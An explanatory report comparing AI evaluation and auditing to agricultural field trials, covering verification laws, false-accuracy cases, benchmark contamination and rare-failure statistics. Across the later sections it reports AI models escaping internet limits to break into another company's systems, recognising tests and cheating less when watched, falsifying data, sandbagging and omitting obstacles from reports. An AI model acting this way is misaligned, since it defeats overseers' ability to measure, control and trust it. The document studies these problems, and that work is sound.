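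Virginia has gone less far. Its law, SB 384, requires state officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible, according to DLA Piper. In Congress, two legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". The draft, which has no legal force, would require large developers to hire verifiers that the federal government licenses and oversees.

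### When false accuracy claims break the law

Consumer-protection agencies can act against false performance claims, usually after people have bought the product. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, close to the 50% expected from random guessing on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts.

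Much of this 45-point gap may have come from a change in conditions between training and use. According to the FTC, Workado had trained the model to classify academic writing but sold it for a much wider range of texts. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

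State officials have brought similar cases. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a verifier would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no serious errors.

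These cases show that an accuracy figure can have legal consequences. But an agency first has to notice the claim, find evidence against it and decide the case is worth pursuing. A benchmark score with accurate small print is also harder to challenge than a flat promise of 98%, even if few customers will get that score.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

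| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Differences between written policy and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | Parts of the system's internal workings, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
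| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The level measures confidence in the finding, not the quality of the company's work. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

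Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4, the highest, could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all the most advanced AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that level 1 was already achievable and levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

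The proposal covers safety and security. Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with 300 recent entries in a database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very serious harm. Their example of a less serious incident is a machine-learning book with invented citations. Errors like that can waste a lot of an office's time, but the proposed audits would not cover them.

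Some of the methods would still work for performance claims. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for cherry-picked results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, which would have exposed the special version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a leaderboard. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a product can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to come with stated conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

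### Whether companies act on the findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for companies' responses to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 211 findings of possible safety hazards in particular models or companies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

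For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company described a measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and credited the evaluation for it. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86%, because a company may fix a problem quietly or announce the fix without crediting whoever found it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers addressed before release. But an outsider can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a problem or ignored it. The Belfer Center recommends formal duties to respond and follow up, as in food and transport regulation.

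The study covers safety findings, so it doesn't show what developers do when a tester can't reproduce a benchmark score. Developers may have less reason to respond in that case, since an exaggerated score rarely endangers anyone.

### Evaluators' dependence on developers

During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and did the work with a model from the same family as those it was investigating.

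The credits show how much METR's investigation depended on the company it was investigating, though they don't show that its findings were biased, and METR says it took no fee. If OpenAI had refused to provide them, METR would have had to find $400,000 elsewhere or examine less. It would have needed OpenAI's permission to see the internal records no matter who paid for the computing. The related model that METR used might also have overlooked the same things as the agents it was helping to investigate.

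*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers generally control the terms of outside evaluation, and that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few companies. It also describes tensions over publishing findings at an evaluation business that Anthropic set up with the consulting firm Accenture. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about evaluators' independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them.

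Dependence on the developer is less of a problem when checking performance claims, because a verifier can buy the product once it is on sale. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 testers, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators needed the company's approval to publish work done before the release, but not to publish independent tests of the released model. The main things such verifiers lack are money and a reason to test the claims that matter to buyers.

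### Five things to borrow from farming

Five ideas drawn from farm institutions could fill this gap. Applying them to AI is an inference, and the costs in the examples are illustrative, not estimates from real programmes.

| Borrowing | Source of the gap it mainly reduces | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the published claim | Selective publication and conditions | A benchmark runner or a government agency |
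| Pooled reports | Scoring and conditions | A committee of universities |
| Paid entry into common trials | Selective publication and conditions | A university or a testing company |
| A levy | Selective publication | A legislature, or a trade association of buyers |
| Local advisers | Users and conditions | Extension services, community colleges or trade associations |

### Testing the claim that the developer published

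A verifier would start from the developer's own announcement, as Nebraska does with tractors. It would buy the model that ordinary customers get, repeat the advertised test and publish the two results side by side. It could also run the test at the settings most customers use, to show how much of the score depends on extra computing power.

The verifier can repeat a random sample of the scores. If repeating one row of scores costs $5,000 in computing and staff time, the forty or so rows in the GPT-6 Astra announcement would cost about $200,000, and a random ten would cost $50,000. If a developer had overstated its scores in eight of forty rows, a random ten would include at least one of the eight 92% of the time. Since the developer can't predict which rows the verifier will draw, it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

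With 500 new tasks, the verifier still couldn't reliably detect an overstatement of 2 points, because a score of about 40% would have a standard error of 2.2 points. It should announce beforehand how large a shortfall counts as a failure. It would also need the developer's test setup, which developers often don't publish.

The best objection to independent checks is that an accurate score can still measure the wrong thing, as METR's maintainers showed with SWE-bench. Official approval of the score might make buyers trust it too much. Developers could also avoid the check by replacing numbers with vague praise. Nebraska's engineers limited this by measuring power and fuel use on every tractor. An AI verifier could run a few standard tests on every model, whatever its developer had advertised.

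Even with these limits, this is probably the easiest practice to borrow first. Benchmark runners already have the software and staff, and they can test a model on sale without a new law or the developer's cooperation.

### Pooled reports by a standing committee

A committee of universities could pool workplace trials of AI tools, as NCERA-103 does with trials of soil products. Each university would test the same tool in its own offices, with a control and an agreed definition of finished work, and the committee would publish all the results together. Measuring finished work would deal with the scoring problem that remains in benchmark tests.

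As with strip trials, the number of sites matters more than the total number of comparisons. Suppose the true gain from a support assistant varies between universities with a standard deviation of 2 requests a day, and results vary by the same amount between offices within a university. Testing sixty offices at one university would estimate the average gain across universities with a standard error of 2.0 requests a day, while testing three offices at each of twenty universities would reduce the standard error to 0.5. If each of the twenty universities spent $15,000 on staff time, the report would cost $300,000, plus subscriptions.

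Expert panels on AI already exist, but they have a different task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), for example, has an international advisory panel. A similar panel could review office trials, but someone would have to run the trials first.

The main difficulty is that AI models are replaced quickly. Only five months separated Claude Fable 5 from Fable 5.2, so an eight-week trial in twenty universities, followed by analysis and review, could easily finish after the developer had replaced the model. The committee could publish results as they came in and test the same kinds of work each time, so that readers could at least see which jobs gain most from each generation of tools. Another difficulty is that university offices differ from law firms and factories, and adding more universities wouldn't fix that.

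### Paid entry into common trials

AI developers could pay a fixed fee to enter a model in a yearly or quarterly trial, much as seed companies do in university variety trials. One tester would run every entry on new tasks with the same tools and budget, so buyers would no longer have to compare scores that developers copied from one another's reports.

The tasks need to be new because a model's training data may contain the questions or answers from older tests, a problem called *contamination*. Writing new tasks would probably be the largest expense. If a set of tasks costs $600,000 and running each model costs $20,000, the fee per model would be $40,000 with thirty entries and $80,000 with ten. A small developer might not be able to afford $80,000.

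How much the trial reduced selective publication would depend on its rules for withdrawing entries. If developers could test private variants and publish only the best, the trial would repeat the problem on Chatbot Arena. Developers should have to name each entry before testing begins, and the tester should publish every score.

Developers could still decline to enter if they expected to do badly. The tester could buy access to a missing model and enter it at its own expense, but it would then have to raise the other entrants' fees or find money elsewhere. A harder problem is that a few large developers might supply most of the entries. A tester that would lose a third of its income if one company left has a reason to choose tasks that company likes, even if the fee never depends on the score.

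### A levy on users or sellers

A levy like the one soybean farmers pay would keep a verifier from depending on a single client. Illinois and California let the developer pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues say that at level 3 someone other than the audited company should pay, and call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

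A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $500,000 a year from a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million. That would cover one level 1 audit at the middle of the estimated range, or the computing credits for METR's OpenAI investigation. The levy could instead apply to what users spend on AI. A firm that gives 240 support staff an assistant at $9 per person per day, for 250 days a year, spends $540,000. It would pay $540 under a 0.1% levy, and a thousand such firms would raise $540,000.

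The levy would probably have to be compulsory. Firms could read the public results without paying, so a voluntary fund would tend to shrink. A trade association could start small by charging its members, much as the Iowa Soybean Association works for its own farmers, but a general levy would need a law.

Whoever pays will want a say in what gets tested. If sellers pay, they may seek seats on the board and steer it towards questions that don't threaten them. A board with a majority of users would be safer, and it could choose products by how many people use them or how many complaints they attract. Sellers would probably pass part of the cost on to customers. The levy wouldn't give a verifier access to unreleased models or internal records, so it would help checks of performance claims more than safety audits.

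### Local advisers

An adviser on AI tools could help an accounts office the way extension advisers help farms. She could look at the office's invoices and software and suggest which jobs to try the tool on. She could then set up a small trial, randomly choose the weeks in which staff use the tool, and show them how to check its output. Of the five practices borrowed from farming, this one most directly helps with differences between users.

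The evidence for such help is mixed. Coaching seems to have helped Penda Health's clinicians, but staff help made no significant difference with the Chinese hospitals' chatbot, probably because the chatbot was already easy to use. Advisers will therefore probably help most where a tool needs skilful instructions or careful checking.

Suppose an adviser costs $150,000 a year, including travel and overheads, and helps 50 offices, or $3,000 per office. If the advice raised the gain by one resolved request per person per day, worth $6 in staff time, an office of 20 people would save $120 a day, and the advice would pay for itself in 25 working days. With a tenth of that increase, it would take a year.

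The strongest argument against a public advisory service is that it would struggle to keep up with the products and to reach enough offices. Private consultants already offer similar help, but some earn money from the software they recommend. Public advisers would avoid that conflict and could share what they learned in one office with the next. They would still need independent results, because with only the developer's announcement they couldn't tell an office much more than a salesperson could.

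## Where the comparison between crops and AI fails

An extension adviser can use the results of a fertilizer trial for years because the product stays the same and works the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. AI evaluators can't assume either of these things about a model. They can mostly allow for staff who share a tool or learn from it, but they have more trouble with models that change every few weeks, were trained on the test questions, or behave differently when tested. They also have no standard unit of output like the bushel, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any trial.

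### Models change faster than trials finish

OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a report on a model's safety, with each major release. In 2026, it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September. It added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card on 22 September. On 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* described an update to both models, which kept their names. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* came out on 17 November.

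An eight-week trial of GPT-6 Astra that started on its release day would have ended less than three weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

A hosted AI service, which runs on the developer's computers, can change halfway through a trial, while seed stays the same from planting to harvest. Farmers usually choose seed once a year. Farm products do get replaced over time. Seed companies bring out new varieties every year, and Pivot Bio reported on a successor to ProveN, called ProveN G3, two years after the universities published their 2023 summary of the ProveN trials.

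A result from an older version of a model is not always a safe minimum for a newer one, even though newer versions are usually better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An office that had measured how long it took to check the older model's output might need to allow more time for the new one.

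Outside testers can work quickly when they don't have to wait for real work to come in. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. In between, OpenAI responded to the findings by replacing an early variant that had rarely refused one kind of dangerous request with one that refused every such request.

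A workplace trial can't be that short, but a firm doesn't have to start again with every release. Agronomists link trials from different years by growing the same "check" variety in each. A firm could similarly compare each new model with the one before it and add the difference to the original gain. In the twelve-office example, the support assistant added 3 requests a day, with a standard error of 0.56. If the next version adds 1 more, with a standard error of 0.4, the total gain is 4 and its standard error is √(0.56² + 0.4²) = 0.69. The standard error grows with each upgrade, reaching 0.98 after four such upgrades, so the firm would eventually need another trial comparing the tool with no tool.

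The fast turnover of AI models therefore changes the method more than it weakens the comparison with crops. But a farmer can look at a variety's average over three seasons, and this is rarely possible for AI because few models stay current through even two year-ends in an accounts office.

### Tests that a model can learn

Contamination can raise a model's benchmark score without making the model more useful. For example, the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, and so do the fixes that programmers wrote for them. Developers train models on public code, so a model's training data may include the answers to problems it is later tested on.

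OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting with a specific name that the task description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled both the name and the software version that had introduced the setting.

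To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task on the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to find out what the other model remembered. A judge model graded how much each reply revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't included too much of the answer in its questions. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

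OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. If GPT-5.2 solved those 31 tasks only because it had seen them, contamination added 6.2 points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. Memorization could also have helped with easier tasks, where it would be harder to notice.

Faulty tests make contamination harder to measure. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required something that the problem description left out. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82 and solved everything else, it would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve without inside knowledge. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

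OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation, even though it had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these have lax tests that accept incomplete work, so a model can pass them fairly easily. A model that failed all the other broken tasks could score only about 76%. Unless the audit was too strict, the leading models must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair tests by guessing or remembering the missing requirement.

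The first of evaluators' two main defences is to keep the answers out of the training data. Experts can write the tasks in private, as they did for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and evaluators can leave the tasks unpublished. If evaluators publish a test, they can add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. This works only if developers look for it. Even a private test can be exposed, because an evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to the developer's computers.

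The other defence is to keep writing new tasks, which also gives an estimate of the contamination. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 old public tasks and 72% on 500 new ones of the same kind. The difference is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 13. Some of that difference may not be contamination, because it's hard to make the new tasks exactly as difficult as the old ones.

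Contamination is only a mild problem in farm trials. A seed company that knows where a university runs its trials can enter varieties that suit the soil there, but it can't know next summer's weather. A workplace trial of AI has the same advantage, since next month's invoices don't exist when the developer trains the model. Contamination is a good reason to distrust an old public benchmark and to run something closer to a strip trial.

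### Tests that a model can recognise

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars turned their pollution controls fully on during the tests, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the excess by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

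A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Seed can't recognise a test, and a tractor can do so only if an engineer programs it to. Researchers call this ability in models *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how reliably models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

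OpenAI looked for signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. The simulation was realistic enough that a judge model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, wrongly picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

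The rates were much higher in more artificial tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the same system card, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how well the model behaves. According to Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

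A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test in their reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two situations compared. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was similar, at 57%, when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed evaluation awareness.

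The newest models may react more to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment and calls it very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one task and one very obvious clue, but a difference that large would make an ordinary safety test greatly understate how often a model misbehaves.

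Claims about everyday performance are probably at less risk. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites Li and colleagues' finding that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability. A developer trains a model to read invoices correctly everywhere, which gives the model little incentive to read them more accurately in a test. Some models, however, have deliberately done worse in tests.

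Measuring the product in ordinary use worked for cars, and it works here too. In the Tanzanian cowpea trial, researchers hid the type of seed from the farmers. An evaluator of AI has to hide the trial from the product, which an office does almost automatically when it tests a tool on its real invoices. Dangerous situations can't be tested this way, because nobody should give an agent a real chance to leak customers' data to see what happens. Safety testers will still need simulations, and they will have to keep checking whether models can detect the simulation.

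### No equivalent of the bushel

A farmer can compare a fungicide, a seed and a fertilizer because all three produce extra bushels, and a bushel has a market price. A general-purpose assistant may draft emails, check contracts and write code. These tasks have no natural common unit, so no single number can summarize an assistant's benefit the way "8 bushels an acre" summarizes an additive's.

The comparison between crops and AI may fail because a good model tends to be good at everything. Berriche and colleagues found that a single underlying factor explained 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. But the models ranged from GPT-5.4 to much smaller ones with only 8 billion parameters, and a gap that wide could by itself produce consistent differences across tasks. A buyer choosing among the best few models would probably find that their ranking changes more from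 task to task.

Berriche and colleagues found that the rankings of ten models matched poorly within two pairs of tasks that asked for nearly the same thing. Excluding ties, the tasks in each pair put only about five out of eight pairs of models in the same order, when chance alone would give four. Much of the disagreement came from scoring, since one task might give partial credit where the other gave none. Even a consistent ability score would not measure what a model's work is worth in money.

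Testing one use at a time solves much of this. Mukundan and colleagues argue that evidence has to support a particular claim for a particular use. Their example is software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors can define the disease and see it in the image, so researchers could check the software's answers against those of eye specialists. A good result supports using the software to detect the disease, but a clinic would need further evidence to use it to guide treatment.

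Farmers already work this way on a smaller scale. The Kenyan researchers had to test their fertilizer packages on maize and soybean separately, and a farmer who assumed that the results for one crop applied to the other would have made an expensive mistake.

An office can then combine its results by using hours of staff time as the common unit. Suppose it has 1,000 staff hours of work a month and tests an assistant on its three main jobs:

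| Job | Hours a month now | Change with the assistant | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 600 | −20% | 120 |
| Emails to suppliers | 250 | −10% | 25 |
| Monthly reports | 50 | +10% | −5 |
| Everything else | 100 | Not tested | Unknown |

The three tests cover 90% of the work and show a saving of 140 hours. If the remaining work takes between 50% less time and 30% more with the assistant, the total saving is between 110 and 190 hours. That range may be enough for the office to decide whether to subscribe.

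Hours saved are a rougher measure of AI's value than bushels are of a crop's, because an hour saved on a report is worth little if the report misleads the directors. Some of the most valuable uses of AI may also be jobs the office never did before, such as checking every old contract for errors. The office has no earlier results to use as a control for these jobs, so it has to judge for itself what the work is worth.

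Developers can't use this remedy for their own claims. If each pooled report cost $300,000, as in the university committee example, testing 1,000 uses would cost $300 million, and the model would be out of date long before the committee finished. The comparison with farming holds for a buyer with a few main jobs, but not for a developer claiming that a model is better at work in general.

### Failures that are too rare for a trial

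A trial that measures average gain can miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, even if that failure matters more than the gain. In the twelve-office trial, 240 people with the assistant would each resolve about 43 requests a day for 20 days, or roughly 206,000 in total. About two such failures should occur, but if reviewers grade only 2,000 of the replies, they have about a 2% chance of seeing one.

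Finding no failures still puts a limit on how common they are. If a tool fails with probability *p* each time, and each use is independent of the others, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 2,000 error-free replies, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 1 in 667. By the same rule, a verifier would need 300,000 error-free summaries to support Pieces Technologies' claim of a rate below 1 in 100,000.

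OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks is a larger example. Its monitor flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged nothing at the highest level of severity, which covers actions that form part of a wider harmful plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of such actions could still be up to about 1 in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that would be as many as 55 a day.

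This calculation assumes that the monitor misses nothing. If it caught only 80% of these actions, the bound would rise to about 1 in 14,500. The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose an office checks 20,000 invoices from 200 suppliers and finds no errors. If the tool's errors depend on the layout of a supplier's invoices, the office has tested only 200 layouts, and up to 1.5% of other layouts could still cause errors.

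The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do. The 3/*n* rule would put the rate below 0.015%. Without that explanation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), about eleven times the bound. OpenAI warns in the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

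Rare failures can cancel an average gain. In the twelve-office example, each person handles 3 extra requests a day, worth $18, and the assistant costs $9 per person per day. The firm therefore gains $9 per person per day, or about 21 cents per request. If one request in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the firm loses money once such a failure costs more than about $21,000.

Farm trials, like AI evaluations, can miss a widely shared weakness. In 1970 a new strain of a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most hybrids shared an inherited trait that made them vulnerable to it. Those hybrids had done well in years of yield trials. A widely used AI model could likewise make the same mistake in thousands of offices on the same day.

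Strip trials are the wrong tool for finding rare harms, even with more strips or more offices. Testers can instead look for failures directly by creating difficult situations. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These figures don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the difference shows that clearer instructions help.

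After a rollout, a firm can keep a record of every serious error and share it with other users, since thousands of firms together will see failures that no single firm would. It can also limit the damage from any one failure. If a person has to approve every refund above $500, a single bad refund can't cost close to $21,000. The firm would also need a daily limit, in case the assistant makes the same mistake a hundred times before anyone notices.
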